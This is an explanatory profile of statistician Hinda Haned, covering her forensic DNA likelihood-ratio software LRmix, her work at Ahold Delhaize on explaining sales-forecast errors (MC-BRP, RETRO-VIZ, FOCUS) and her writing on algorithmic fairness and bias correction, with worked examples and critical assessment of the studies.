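# Hinda Haned: from forensic DNA statistics to responsible AI in industry and academia

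## Her career and her work on DNA evidence

Hinda Haned is a statistician and data scientist who has worked on DNA evidence, machine learning in industry, and the responsible use of algorithms. She received her doctorate in applied statistics from the University of Lyon in 2010 and joined the Netherlands Forensic Institute the same year. She worked there as a research statistician until 2015, developing statistical models and open-source software for DNA profiles that are hard to interpret. In 2014 she won a European Union grant to develop more such software and run workshops on the statistics of DNA evidence.

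In 2015 she moved to the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize as lead data scientist, and in 2018 she became principal scientist there. Her research on explaining forecasting errors grew out of her work there. Also in 2018, the University of Amsterdam named her professor by special appointment of Data Science, in a chair established on behalf of the Béta Plus Foundation. In *From Research to Application In Data Science Teams*, a talk for entrepreneurs, Haned (2022) called herself an "endowed professor", which fits a post tied to a foundation.

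It is less clear when she left Ahold Delhaize. In the same talk she dated her time as lead data scientist in "retail/pharma" to roughly 2015 to 2020, without saying when the retail part ended. The pharma part is presumably Janssen Biologics in Leiden. An undated profile, TU Wien's *Hinda Haned*, lists her as Senior Lead Data Analytics there and as endowed professor in Amsterdam, so the two posts overlapped. By June 2022 she was speaking for Owls & Arrows, the company she founded for data science consultancy and algorithmic auditing, and she has since been developing a label for judging how useful an AI project is likely to be. Bruegel's *Hinda Haned*, for an event in September 2023, still listed her as endowed professor in Amsterdam and as co-director of the Civic AI Lab, a research group. It is unclear from the sources consulted whether she holds the chair today.

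### Incomplete profiles

A forensic DNA profile records which variants a person carries at a dozen or so fixed places in the genome, called markers. Everyone has two variants at each marker, one from each parent, and they may be identical. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and plots each variant it detects as a peak on a chart. If several people left the trace, their peaks appear on the same chart, which doesn't show whose peaks are whose, as Koks (2026) explains in *Statistical analysis of replicate measurements of DNA mixtures*.

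Very small samples add two kinds of error. The copying may fail for a variant that a contributor carries, leaving it out of the profile (drop-out), or a stray variant that no contributor carries may appear (drop-in).

For years laboratories had no good way to calculate the strength of a match to such profiles. *The NFI experience with the statistical evaluation of complex DNA mixtures* (Kloosterman, 2014), written by a scientist at the institute, describes its practice in 2012. The institute calculated the strength of a match only if it could assume that every variant of every donor had shown up. In practice, this limited the calculation to profiles of one person and complete mixtures of two, occasionally three. The institute reported other cases as a "match without statistical interpretation" or as "cannot be excluded". In those cases, a court could learn that the suspect matched, but not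 whether one person in ten or one in a billion would match as well.

The missing number was the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under a rival one. Usually the prosecution's hypothesis is that the suspect contributed to the trace, and the defence's is that an unknown, unrelated person did. The ratio is easy to calculate for a clean trace from one person. If the trace shows two different variants at a marker and the suspect carries both, the evidence has a probability of 1 under the prosecution's hypothesis. Under the defence's, its probability is the share of the population with that pair, which is twice the product of the two variants' frequencies. If each variant has a frequency of 0.1, the ratio is 1 / (2 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 50. Multiplying ratios of 50 across fifteen markers gives about 3 × 10²⁵.

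One missing variant wrecks this calculation, because a suspect whose variant is absent then has a probability of zero of having left the trace alone. Analysts sometimes got round that by leaving out the awkward marker. Haned, Slooten and Gill (2012), in *Exploratory data analysis for the interpretation of low template DNA mixtures*, objected that this treats the marker as neutral, with a ratio of 1, when it may really count in the suspect's favour. (Klaas Slooten worked at the forensic institute and at VU University Amsterdam, Peter Gill at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health and the University of Oslo.)

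### What LRmix computes

Haned's remedy was LRmix, a program in forensim, her free package for the statistical software R. It uses a model that James Curran and colleagues had published in 2005. The model assigns probabilities to drop-out and drop-in, so a mismatch makes a hypothesis less likely without ruling it out. For every pair of variants that an unknown contributor might carry, LRmix multiplies the pair's frequency by the probability that a person with that pair would leave exactly this trace, then adds up the results. It doesn't need to consider every possible pair for the suspect, because his variants are known.

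Here is an illustration with invented numbers for a single marker. The trace shows only variant A, which has a frequency of 0.1. The suspect carries A and B, and the rival hypothesis is that one unknown person left the trace. Without drop-out the suspect would be excluded. Suppose instead that a single copy drops out with probability 0.2, a double copy with probability 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and that drop-in has probability 0.05. If the suspect left the trace, then A survived (0.8), B dropped out (0.2) and nothing strayed in (0.95), which multiplies to 0.152. An unknown person could have left it in three ways:

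| Variants of the unknown person | Share of population | Probability of a trace showing only A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.01 | 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912 | 0.00912 |
| A and some other variant | 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.152 | 0.02736 |
| No A at all | 0.81 | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0002 | 0.00016 |

In the last row, both of the person's own variants dropped out and a stray A appeared. The products add up to 0.0366, and dividing 0.152 by this sum gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.1. The ratio is about 2.6 with drop-out at 0.05 and about 4.7 with drop-out at 0.5. All three ratios are weak evidence against the suspect.

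If the drop-out probability is only 0.01, the ratio falls to about 0.84. A ratio below 1 favours him, because when variants rarely go missing, the absence of B is a reason to think that somebody else left the trace. An analyst who skipped this marker would have missed that evidence.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

Drop-in is the easier of the two probabilities to estimate, because a laboratory can count stray variants in blank samples. Bleka, Benschop and colleagues, in *A comparative study of qualitative and quantitative models*, found 80 stray variants in 14,757 blanks, or 0.00036 per marker, far below the 0.05 in the illustration. Haned and colleagues treated 0.05 as roughly the upper limit for their method and advised analysts who see several unexplained variants to assume an extra contributor instead.

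The drop-out probability varies from trace to trace and nobody knows its true value, so they tried the whole range and looked at how the ratio changed. They also relaxed the older model so that an analyst could give each contributor a different drop-out probability and use different values under the two hypotheses.

The first test used a real case, in which a sample taken from a victim contained DNA from two people. When they gave the suspect and the unknown person who replaces him the same drop-out probability, the ratio stayed between about 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, whatever value they chose. When they varied the two probabilities separately, the ratio ranged from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁴⁰, so an expert free to pick both values could have reached any conclusion.

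Haned and colleagues therefore used simulation to set limits on the drop-out values. They generated 10,000 mixtures from the supposed contributors, removed variants at random at each possible drop-out rate, and looked for the rates that left 46 variants, the number in the real trace. This gave a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.26 under the prosecution's hypothesis and 0.01 to 0.22 under the defence's. Within those limits, they reported a ratio between 10⁸ and 10¹¹. This interval seems inconsistent with their first result, in which equal drop-out values gave a ratio of at least 10¹³, because a value of 0.1 under both hypotheses falls within both ranges.

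A harder case was a bloodstain with DNA from at least three people, which the laboratory had measured three times. The ratio ranged from 10⁻⁵⁶ to 10⁷⁴ without the simulation's limits and from 10⁷ to 10¹³ with them, and the paper suggested reporting the lower bound. The simulation is crude, since it uses only the total count of variants, but it narrowed the range from 130 orders of magnitude to six.

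They also ran both cases through likeLTD, a program by the statistician David Balding. For the two-person mixture, its likelihood ratio was within a factor of about four of their figures. For the three-person mixture, it was 4.8 × 10¹⁰, roughly 200 to 3,500 times higher than the 1.4 × 10⁷ to 2.4 × 10⁸ from their own model. The two programs handle drop-out differently. LikeLTD searches for the drop-out values that make the evidence most probable under each hypothesis. For this suspect, most of whose variants were in the trace, those values were between 0.008 and 0.024, whereas the simulation had allowed 0.22 to 0.58. Haned and colleagues concluded that "there is no single true LR".

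*New Methodological Framework to Interpret Complex DNA Profiles Using Likelihood Ratios* (Gill and Haned, 2013) added guidelines for complex mixtures and a second check. The analyst replaces the suspect's profile with those of simulated random people and recalculates the likelihood ratio each time. If their ratios are about as high as the suspect's, a high ratio is weak evidence against the suspect.

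A training case shows why this matters. In *Introduction to the LRmix program of the Forensim R package*, slides adapted from a 2013 workshop by Haned and Gill, Hansson worked through a sexual assault with two suspects. The prosecution's hypothesis, that the victim and both men had contributed DNA, gave a likelihood ratio of about 460,000. Hansson then replaced each suspect in turn with each of 1,000 random men. With the first suspect replaced, the ratio fell to a median of about 10⁻¹⁷. With the second replaced, the median was still about 5,000, and the ratio exceeded ten million for more than one random man in twenty. The high joint ratio had come mainly from the first suspect's DNA. Tested separately, the first man had a ratio of about 20 million and the second about 0.0025, which is evidence in the second man's favour.

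Hansson said the purpose of this exploration was to avoid a "black-box" answer. Gill and Haned proposed the program LRmix as a standard basic model against which others could measure improvements, and warned readers not to confuse that with "the best model".

### Eighteen laboratories, two cases

A method for the courts should also give the same answer when different laboratories use it. Haned and Gill taught a course in Madrid in 2012, and afterwards 18 laboratories analysed two invented cases with LRmix. Prieto, Haned and colleagues reported the results in *Euroforgen-NoE collaborative exercise on LRmix to demonstrate standardization of the interpretation* (2014). The organisers specified in advance a starting value of 0.5 for drop-out, a drop-in probability of 0.05, and one Spanish database of variant frequencies. The laboratories formulated the hypotheses themselves, ran the sensitivity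 analysis, chose a final drop-out value and wrote a statement for the court.

The first case was a rape, and the sample was a mixture of DNA from the victim and the suspect in which a single variant had dropped out. Every laboratory compared the same two hypotheses, and the final likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.03 × 10¹⁷. The small differences came from the choice of drop-out value.

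The second case was nastier. A woman's dismembered body had been found, her husband was a butcher with a cut on his hand, and the judge wanted to know whether her DNA was on his knife. Ten of her variants had dropped out of the trace. The laboratories could now also decide for themselves which peaks to count, and they did not all compare the same hypotheses:

| Prosecution's hypothesis | Defence's hypothesis | Evaluations | Final likelihood ratio |
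|---|---|---|---|
| Husband and victim | Husband and an unknown person | 16 | 1.5 × 10⁵ to 3.6 × 10⁵ |
| Husband and victim | Two unknown people | 3 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Unknown person and victim | Two unknown people | 1 | 1,091 |
| Husband and victim | Victim and an unknown person | 2 | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ and 6.9 × 10¹⁵ |

The evaluations within each of the first two rows agree closely. (The 3.6 × 10⁵ came from a laboratory that had to omit one marker because of a computer problem; the other 15 evaluations stayed below 3 × 10⁵.) Between those rows, the ratio jumps by a factor of several hundred billion. Most of that jump comes from the husband's DNA rather than the victim's. If the defence's hypothesis leaves him out, his DNA on the knife also raises the ratio in the prosecution's favour, even though he had already admitted cutting himself with it. The last row doesn't address the judge's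 question, because both of its hypotheses put the victim's DNA on the knife.

Three laboratories made all the mistakes. Two of them misinterpreted the likelihood ratio in their statements to the court. They wrote that the hypothesis was so many times more probable, but the ratio only measures how much more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if the alternative is. This is the classic error with likelihood ratios, and they made it shortly after taking a course on the subject.

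Prieto and colleagues called the exercise the first demonstration that laboratories could reach uniform results on complex mixtures. It is good evidence that trained people get the same number when they use the same program to answer the same question, with several settings fixed for them. Because the exercise relied on a single program, it couldn't test whether that number is right.

### Peak heights

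The main objection to LRmix is that it ignores the height of the peaks. People who left more DNA produce taller peaks, so height helps to sort out whose variant is whose, but LRmix records only whether a variant is there. It also does not model stutter, the small false peaks that copying produces next to real ones, or the decay of old DNA. Kloosterman acknowledged these gaps in 2014. In his demonstration on a mixture of DNA from four known people, the model gave a ratio of 0.44 for one true donor and only 27 for the donor who had supplied the most DNA.

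Haned and colleagues had answered the objection in 2012. They argued that peak heights in tiny samples vary so much that they carry little information, and that the two kinds of model must then converge. Models that use peak heights also need assumptions about how the heights vary, which each laboratory has to check on its own equipment. They conceded that such models should in principle extract more information from the data and give higher ratios.

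Bleka and colleagues tested this with EuroForMix, a program that does use peak heights. Gill helped to develop both programs, so the comparison was not between rival groups. The team took 59 samples, most of them three-person mixtures, made from the DNA of known people, and compared each with 33 reference profiles. They calculated every ratio twice, once with the best-fitting parameter values and once with a conservative method that deliberately takes a low estimate.

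| | LRmix | EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|
| True contributors with a ratio below 1 (of 228), best fit | 28 | 5 |
| True contributors with a ratio below 1 (of 228), conservative | 67 | 11 |
| Non-contributors with a ratio above 1 (of 2,634), best fit | 17 | 121 |
| Non-contributors with a ratio above 1 (of 2,634), conservative | 4 | 5 |

LRmix missed 29% of the true contributors, and EuroForMix missed 5%. LRmix appears safer for an innocent person when best-fitting values are used, but the false ratios were all below 200, and this advantage disappears with the conservative method, which Bleka and colleagues recommend for reports to a court.

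EuroForMix had the greatest advantage over LRmix when the person of interest had left much less DNA than someone else in the mixture. It could still support a true contributor with as many as 11 missing variants, whereas LRmix began to fail after three. Bleka and colleagues expect the two programs to give similar results when everybody contributed about equally, or when the mixture contains more people. The 2012 defence therefore still partly holds, but casework often includes mixtures in which one person left much less DNA than another, and peak heights matter in those cases.

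According to Koks, who wrote his thesis at the institute, it has since made the same change and now uses DNAStatistX, a peak-height model closely related to EuroForMix.

### Counting the contributors

With either kind of model, the analyst still has to specify how many people are in the mixture. The simplest method is to count the variants at each marker. Nobody has more than two at a marker, so five variants mean at least three people. But even unrelated people can share variants, and some variants drop out, so this method can easily give too low a number. On the 59 samples of Bleka and colleagues, a statistical estimate based on LRmix got the number of people wrong eight times, and one based on EuroForMix seven times. A forensic scientist who inspected the charts by eye got it wrong three times.

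Haned had been working on this problem since at least 2011, when she and four colleagues compared simple counting with a maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the number of contributors that makes the observed variants most probable. In 2015 she and Corina Benschop of the forensic institute published a study of how a wrong number affects the likelihood ratio. After leaving the institute, she returned to the problem with Benschop, using machine learning. Haned reports on her research page, *Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI*, that a simple classifier can estimate the number of contributors more efficiently than either counting or maximum likelihood.

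## Explaining forecasting errors at Ahold Delhaize

At Ahold Delhaize, Haned worked with people who distrusted forecasts they couldn't follow. The company's analysts predicted sales with simple autoregressive models, which extrapolate from a store's own past sales. The alternatives were ensemble models, which combine many small models and use more than 40 inputs. These were expected to forecast better, but they were black boxes, so users could not trace how the inputs led to a prediction. In her inaugural lecture in Amsterdam, *Fair, Transparent and Accountable Data Science*, Haned (2019) reported users' complaints that some results were counter-intuitive and that the better-performing models were harder to interpret.

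Large errors made this worse. In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues described "algorithm aversion". People who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a human forecaster, and often choose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better. Lucic, Haned and de Rijke asked whether explaining the errors would help in *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2020).

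Ana Lucic was a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam. Her main supervisor was Maarten de Rijke, a professor of artificial intelligence there, and her co-supervisor was Haned, who worked at Ahold Delhaize. The company paid for part of the research. According to Lucic's thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Lucic designed the method for explaining errors, ran the experiments and did most of the writing. Haned and de Rijke, her co-authors, contributed to the writing.

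There is too little evidence to conclude that Haned ran the company's policy on responsible AI. When she became professor, the University of Amsterdam (2018) described her company job as answering business questions with data mining and machine learning, and gave responsible data science as the subject of her new chair. The company's public statement on biased algorithms in 2020 came from its chief executive, Frans Muller, who told a conference that bias should be eliminated as far as possible, RetailDetail reported.

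### How the method works

The method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP), produces contrastive explanations, which show why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative. Here, they show why a forecast was badly wrong instead of reasonable. Lucic and her co-authors assumed that large errors come from input values that were rare in the training data.

They first had to decide which errors are large. Sort all the errors by size, and let Q1 be the value that a quarter of them fall below and Q3 the value that three quarters fall below. An error is large if it exceeds

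Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

This is a common rule for spotting outliers. For example, if Q1 were 20,000 and Q3 were 60,000, any error above 120,000 would count as large.

For each such error, MC-BRP picks the five inputs that mattered most to the forecast. It finds them with LIME, an existing method that varies the inputs around one case, records how the black-box model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model is accurate only near that case, but its coefficients rank the inputs.

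MC-BRP then does the random sampling that gives the method its name. It replaces one of the five inputs with a random value from the range that is normal among reasonable forecasts, and runs the black-box model again. It does this 10,000 times for each input, which gives 50,000 altered versions of the same store in the same month. MC-BRP keeps the versions whose forecast error is no longer large.

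From these it calculates a range for each input, running from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it. It also calculates a trend, which is whether the forecast rises or falls as the input rises. The user sees a table like this one, from the paper:

| Input | Trend | Value | Reasonable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total contract hours | As input increases, sales increase | 9,628 | 4,140 to 6,565 |
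| Advertising costs | As input increases, sales increase | 18,160.67 | 8,290 to 15,322 |
| Number of transactions | As input increases, sales increase | 97,332 | 51,219 to 75,600 |
| Total headcount | As input increases, sales increase | 226 | 95 to 153 |
| Floor surface | As input increases, sales increase | 2,013.6 | 972 to 1,725 |

The store's staff had contracts for 9,628 hours, and the model would have given a reasonable forecast with 4,140 to 6,565. The other four values are also too high. Since lower values would have lowered the forecast, the model had presumably predicted too much. (On Haned's 2019 slide of the same table, sales fall as headcount and floor surface increase. The paper's version is more plausible for a supermarket.)

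MC-BRP holds the actual sales fixed and finds which inputs would have brought the model's forecast near them. An analyst could easily misread this table as advice that the store should have cut its contract hours. The five rows may also all reflect the store's unusually large size, since big, busy shops have more floor space, staff, contract hours and customers.

### How well unusual inputs account for the errors

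Lucic and colleagues tested MC-BRP on the company's records. These covered 563 stores at four-week intervals from 2010 to 2015 and had 45 inputs (or "features") on finances, staff and premises. They trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, on the data up to 2013 and tested it on 12,239 observations from 2014 and 2015. The model had an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in sales. Some of that variation is probably just the difference between big and small stores. About 4% of the model's forecasts had large errors.

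In 48% of the large errors, all five of the most important inputs lay outside their reasonable ranges. The same was true of 24% of the reasonable forecasts. Lucic and colleagues concluded that the explanations are "at least somewhat able to distinguish" the two. That is fair, but because large errors are rare, out-of-range inputs are weaker evidence of one than these percentages suggest. Of 10,000 forecasts, about 400 would have large errors, and 192 of those would have all five inputs out of range. So would about 2,300 of the 9,600 reasonable forecasts. Therefore, only about 8% of forecasts with all five inputs out of range would have large errors, about twice the rate for all forecasts.

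The narrow ranges may be part of the reason. A range of one standard deviation on either side of the mean excludes about a third of the values even in a normal distribution, and if the inputs rise and fall together, they will often fall outside their ranges at the same time.

LIME alone did worse. It listed nearly the same important inputs whether or not a forecast had failed, so its lists did little to explain the errors. Advertising costs, for example, had a share of 18.8% among large errors and 18.7% among reasonable forecasts. The paper describes these as percentages of forecasts, but the shares of all the listed inputs add up to about 95%, so they look like shares of the top-five places. Lucic and colleagues had also tried LIME explanations on some of the company's staff, who could not make sense of the questions about errors.

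### What 75 users made of it

The 75 participants in the user study were researchers from the University of Amsterdam and practitioners from Ahold Delhaize, including data scientists, human resources strategists and senior executives. Everyone took a short tutorial and saw a plot of the model's forecasts against actual sales. Then 44 people saw MC-BRP explanations and 31 did not.

The 44 participants answered three questions that had right and wrong answers. In the first two, they saw the inputs and the explanation and had to say whether the forecast would have a large error. In the third, they knew the outcome and had to say how the inputs should change to produce a reasonable forecast. On each of the first two questions, 84.1% of participants answered correctly, and 75.0% did on the third, an average of 81.1%. The paper's conclusion gives 84.5% and 76.2% instead. Those figures would fit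 42 participants, so they may come from an earlier count.

This is good evidence that people can read the table but weaker evidence that they understand the model, because someone can answer the first two questions just by comparing each value with its range, and guessing gives a score of 50%. The control group couldn't take the same test because the questions make no sense without the explanations.

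Both groups also rated four statements before and after the main part of the study. Their initial ratings did not differ significantly. By the end, the people who had seen explanations agreed much more strongly that they understood why the model makes large errors. The groups still did not differ significantly on whether they trusted the model, whether it mostly gave reasonable outputs, or whether they would support using it as a forecasting tool.

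Among those who saw explanations, the researchers were more willing than the practitioners to trust the model and support its use. Most practitioners were neutral about trusting it, though the project was meant to help the company's own analysts.

With only 75 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect on trust. It is also not obvious that trust should have risen, since the explanations did not make the model more accurate and a person who learns how a model fails may sensibly stay cautious. It would be more useful for people to trust the good forecasts and doubt the bad ones, but the study did not measure whether they did.

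Lucic and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in the design. They recruited the two groups one after the other, and practitioners made up 52% of one and 58% of the other, although the main result held when they analysed practitioners and researchers separately. They also did not compare MC-BRP with another method, because they knew of none that explained errors in numerical forecasts. The study therefore shows that MC-BRP improves people's sense of understanding compared with no explanation, but not whether a simpler table would do as well. Haned reports that the paper won the best student paper award at the FAT* 2020 conference.

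### A warning before the sales are known

A more basic limit of MC-BRP is that it needs the actual sales figure, so it can explain last month's bad forecast but can't flag next month's. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (de Bie, Lucic and Haned, 2021) addresses this problem with RETRO-VIZ, a method for regressors, which are models that predict a number. Kim de Bie and Haned did part of the work while employed at Ahold Delhaize.

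RETRO, the first half, is a score based on the idea that similar cases should get similar predictions. It starts with the training data and removes the 10% of cases on which the model did worst. Among the rest, it looks for the cases most similar to the new one and calculates two distances. The first, d₁, is the average distance between the new case and these neighbours. It is large if the model has seen little like this case before. The second, d₂, is the gap between the model's prediction and the neighbours' average true value. The score combines them:

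R = −(β × d₁ + (1 − β) × d₂).

The default for β is 0.5, which gives both distances equal weight. The team can then rescale the score to run from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a more trustworthy prediction. For data with more than 15 inputs, a small neural network first compresses the inputs to ten, because distances become less informative as the number of inputs grows.

VIZ, the second half, is a chart that plots the new case and its neighbours as lines across the inputs. In one example, the chart shows that a store scored only 0.091 because it had much more floor space and spent more on advertising than its nearest neighbours, yet had about the same predicted sales. De Bie and colleagues point out that an analyst could infer that the true sales would probably be higher than the forecast. This is more useful to somebody planning next month's stock than an explanation given after the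 sales are known.

They tested the score on 13 datasets with nine models each, or 117 combinations, and checked whether low scores went with large errors. The correlation was negative every time, as they had hoped, and averaged −0.561, with a range from −0.017 to −1.000. The strongest results came from a model they had deliberately overfitted to its training data. Without it, the average would be about −0.52. For ten of the datasets, they had to create the shift between training and test data artificially by pushing important inputs beyond their normal range, which a distance measure should easily detect.

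Tree-based models did worse than the others, with an average of −0.393 for random forests (ensembles of many decision trees). A tree can only predict values based on its training data, so d₂ stays small even when the prediction is wrong. On Ahold Delhaize's own sales data, however, the random forest reached −0.650, while linear regression failed, at −0.062. The random forest result matters for the company because the model in the MC-BRP study was also built from trees.

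De Bie and colleagues then showed the charts, without the scores, to 41 data scientists and analysts at the company. Between 93% and 98% chose correctly when asked which of two predictions was more trustworthy, and 68% to 83% gave the right reason when asked to explain why a single prediction was or wasn't trustworthy. The "correct" choice was the prediction with the better RETRO score, not the one with the smaller error. The test therefore shows that people can read the score off the chart, but whether that helps them catch bad forecasts depends on the imperfect correlation described above.

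Opinions were favourable overall, and 88% thought the chart would be useful in operational settings, but only 34% agreed that it gave them everything they needed to judge a prediction. More worryingly, 63% agreed that it showed how accurate the prediction was. De Bie and colleagues counted this as a strength of the chart. But a model can be wrong about an ordinary store, and they warn in the same paper that trustworthiness as measured by RETRO does not equal correctness.

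### The smallest change that alters a decision

In her 2019 lecture, Haned followed the MC-BRP results with a slide titled "Explanations are not enough". People also want to know how to change an outcome. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would produce a different prediction. In Haned's example, a model forecasts 5,000 transactions for next week, and ending free weekend delivery would bring the forecast below 4,000. Lucic's thesis treats "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as interchangeable, but MC-BRP gives a range for each input, while a counterfactual explanation gives a single altered case.

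*FOCUS* (2019), which Lucic and Haned wrote with Harrie Oosterhuis and de Rijke, proposes a method for finding counterfactuals for tree ensembles. Lucic and Oosterhuis designed the method. Gradient descent, the usual approach, changes the inputs little by little in whichever direction brings the prediction closer to flipping. It doesn't work on trees because their predictions change in jumps. If a tree splits on whether a credit score is above 60, raising the score from 58 to 59 changes nothing, so the result doesn't show that this is the right direction.

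FOCUS replaces each of these hard thresholds with a smooth curve. With one setting of the curve, a score of 58 counts as 12% "above 60" and a score of 59 as 27%, which gives the search a slope to follow. FOCUS also smooths the vote among the trees. It then minimises the sum of two penalties, one for leaving the original model's decision unchanged and one for moving far from the original inputs. The smoothed model only guides the search, and a result counts only if it changes the original model's decision.

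The four researchers tested FOCUS on public data about wine quality, loan defaults, reoffending and online purchases. It found a valid counterfactual for every case in all 42 settings. Feature Tweaking, an older method, looks for a change that flips a single tree's prediction, which may not be enough to flip the whole ensemble's. In the 36 settings where they compared the two methods, FOCUS's changes were smaller on average in 20, larger in 8 and not significantly different in 8. FOCUS beat a newer method, DACE, in five of six settings. DACE found counterfactuals for only about 10% to 45% of the cases, and it could not handle the other six models, at least with the free version of the optimisation software it relies on.

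A small change in the data can be hard for a person to make. For one rejected loan applicant, FOCUS suggested raising a credit score by 62 points and cutting the share of available credit in use by 58. Nobody can directly raise a credit score, though the applicant at least learns what to ask about. The suggestion also depends on how distance is measured. For the same person and model, one measure suggested increasing the percentage of accounts with a balance and another suggested decreasing it. The authors describe counterfactuals as a "menu of options" and argue that the person affected should decide which are realistic. They ran no user study. FOCUS also works on yes-or-no classifications, so it does not by itself solve the forecasting problem that Haned started from.

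### Explanations and good judgement

More recent experiments have measured whether people rely on a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which the MC-BRP study did not measure. They used different tasks and kinds of explanation, so they are only indirectly relevant to Haned's work. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people accepting good advice more often. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

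*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had a less encouraging result. Participants saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. Their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after it, while their confidence went up. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have been far more accurate if they had always followed its answers.

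Both results suggest that people's feeling of understanding, the one clear gain in the MC-BRP study, is a poor guide to whether they make better decisions. RETRO-VIZ is the more promising of the two forecasting tools for improving decisions, because it is meant to separate doubtful predictions from sound ones before anyone acts on them. De Bie and colleagues left for future work the question of whether analysts make better decisions when they use it.

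## Fairness in practice and the Civic AI Lab

In her inaugural lecture on 16 October 2019, Haned set out a research programme that covered both sales forecasting, where errors cost a supermarket money, and the use of similar models to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment.

The programme aimed for transparency, fairness and accountability. Transparency meant giving people clear explanations they could act on, and Haned used the forecasting study as an example. Fairness meant avoiding biased conclusions. Accountability meant evaluating potential harms and giving people a way to challenge or change a decision. Haned wanted to pursue all three by studying how users, regulators and data scientists experience a system and how it affects them.

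In its report on the lecture, the University of Amsterdam summed this up as putting "end-users" at the centre of data science, and gave citizens, customers, doctors and policymakers as examples. These people don't always want the same thing, since a doctor uses a model's output while a patient is affected by the result. Several questions in Haned's lecture came from people in the patient's position, such as "Why was I rejected?" and "Can I change the outcome?"

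Haned called fairness "a political construct: someone decides". Data can show that two groups have had different outcomes, but people have to decide whether that difference should carry over into future decisions. Her own principle was to avoid bias "even if it is supported by data", because otherwise a model prolongs existing discrimination.

She also borrowed the researcher Kate Crawford's distinction between harms of allocation and harms of representation. The first occur when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a discount, from a group. The second occur when a system reinforces a group's subordinate position, as an image search for "doctor" might if it returned only men.

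### Six decisions out of twenty

Haned's worked example about allocation has two groups of ten people. The data show a positive outcome for eight people in one group and two in the other. A model that reproduces this pattern gives a positive decision to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

The example then imposes statistical parity, meaning that both groups receive the positive decision at the same rate, here 50%. Three people in the first group lose a positive decision and three in the second gain one. Six of the twenty decisions now differ from the recorded outcomes, so a model that had been perfectly accurate falls to 70% accuracy.

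Statistical parity can be achieved at any shared rate from 20% to 80% by changing just six decisions. At 80%, all six people affected gain, whereas at 20% they all lose. A rate of 50% keeps the total at ten positive decisions, which matters if there are only ten jobs to give out. So even after an organisation has settled on a definition of fairness, someone still has to decide who should bear the burden of meeting it.

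Haned asked her audience what the downside of the intervention is. The answer depends on what the recorded outcomes measure. If they accurately show who would repay a loan, the lender turns away three people who would have repaid and lends to three who won't. This is a real downside, though a lender or a government might still accept it.

Now suppose the outcomes are a company's past hiring decisions. Five people in each group were suitable, but the managers accepted three unsuitable people from the first group and rejected three suitable people from the second. If the intervention reverses exactly those six decisions, all twenty decisions are correct, but accuracy measured against the record drops to 70%.

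Enforcing statistical parity could also lead to more wrong decisions, because it doesn't determine which people to pick. In the worst case, the company rejects three suitable people from the first group and accepts another three unsuitable people from the second. Twelve of the twenty decisions are then wrong, compared with six before.

### Sources of bias and ways to correct it

Whether the record deserves trust depends on how it came about. Haned (2021), in *Defining and mitigating algorithmic bias*, distinguished three sources of bias, simplifying a framework by Harini Suresh and John Guttag:

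- Historical bias comes from inequality in society, so even accurate data contain it. If a company has mostly promoted men, its personnel records will teach a model to prefer men.
- Representation bias arises when the training data include too few people from some group. Haned pointed to Gender Shades, a study that found commercial face-analysis programs much less accurate for women with darker skin.
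- Measurement bias arises when the data are only a stand-in for what the model should learn about. Arrests, for instance, are a poor stand-in for crime because they also depend on where the police patrol.

The remedy depends on the source of the bias. If a dataset has too few faces, collecting more can fix the problem, but collecting more records from the same prejudiced managers would only repeat their prejudice.

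Data scientists can try to correct bias at three points. They can change the training data, add a penalty for unfairness to the objective that the model learns to optimise, or alter the predictions afterwards. Reweighing, a method by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders that Haned listed, changes the training data. It gives every combination of group and outcome this weight:

weight = number expected if group and outcome were unrelated / actual number.

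In the parity example, half of the twenty outcomes are positive, so the expected count in each group is five positive and five negative. The first group's eight positive outcomes each get a weight of 5/8, or 0.625, and its two negative ones each get 5/2, or 2.5. In the second group, the weights are reversed. Positive and negative outcomes then have equal total weight within each group, so a model is less likely to associate either group with success.

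Haned objected that such methods rest on unrealistic assumptions about what data scientists know. She also warned that enforcing fairness can make a model less useful, and that the methods are unreliable. A 2019 comparison by Sorelle Friedler and colleagues had found the methods' results sensitive to changes in the make-up of a dataset. Haned added that organisations usually attempt a correction only after they have built a system and used it to make decisions.

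### The data that practitioners lack

Haned had already made the objection about unrealistic assumptions in 2020, in *A Practitioner’s Perspective on Fairness in AI*, which she wrote with Aysenur Bilgin of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. They drew on their experience as data scientists and argued that researchers typically test fairness tools on public datasets such as COMPAS, which covers American defendants, and a set of German credit records.

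These datasets contain sensitive attributes, personal characteristics such as gender or ethnicity that should not affect how an organisation treats people. Researchers can therefore see which groups a model disadvantages and adjust it. In practice, legal or confidentiality constraints prevent a company from including such attributes directly in its models, and it may not have them at all.

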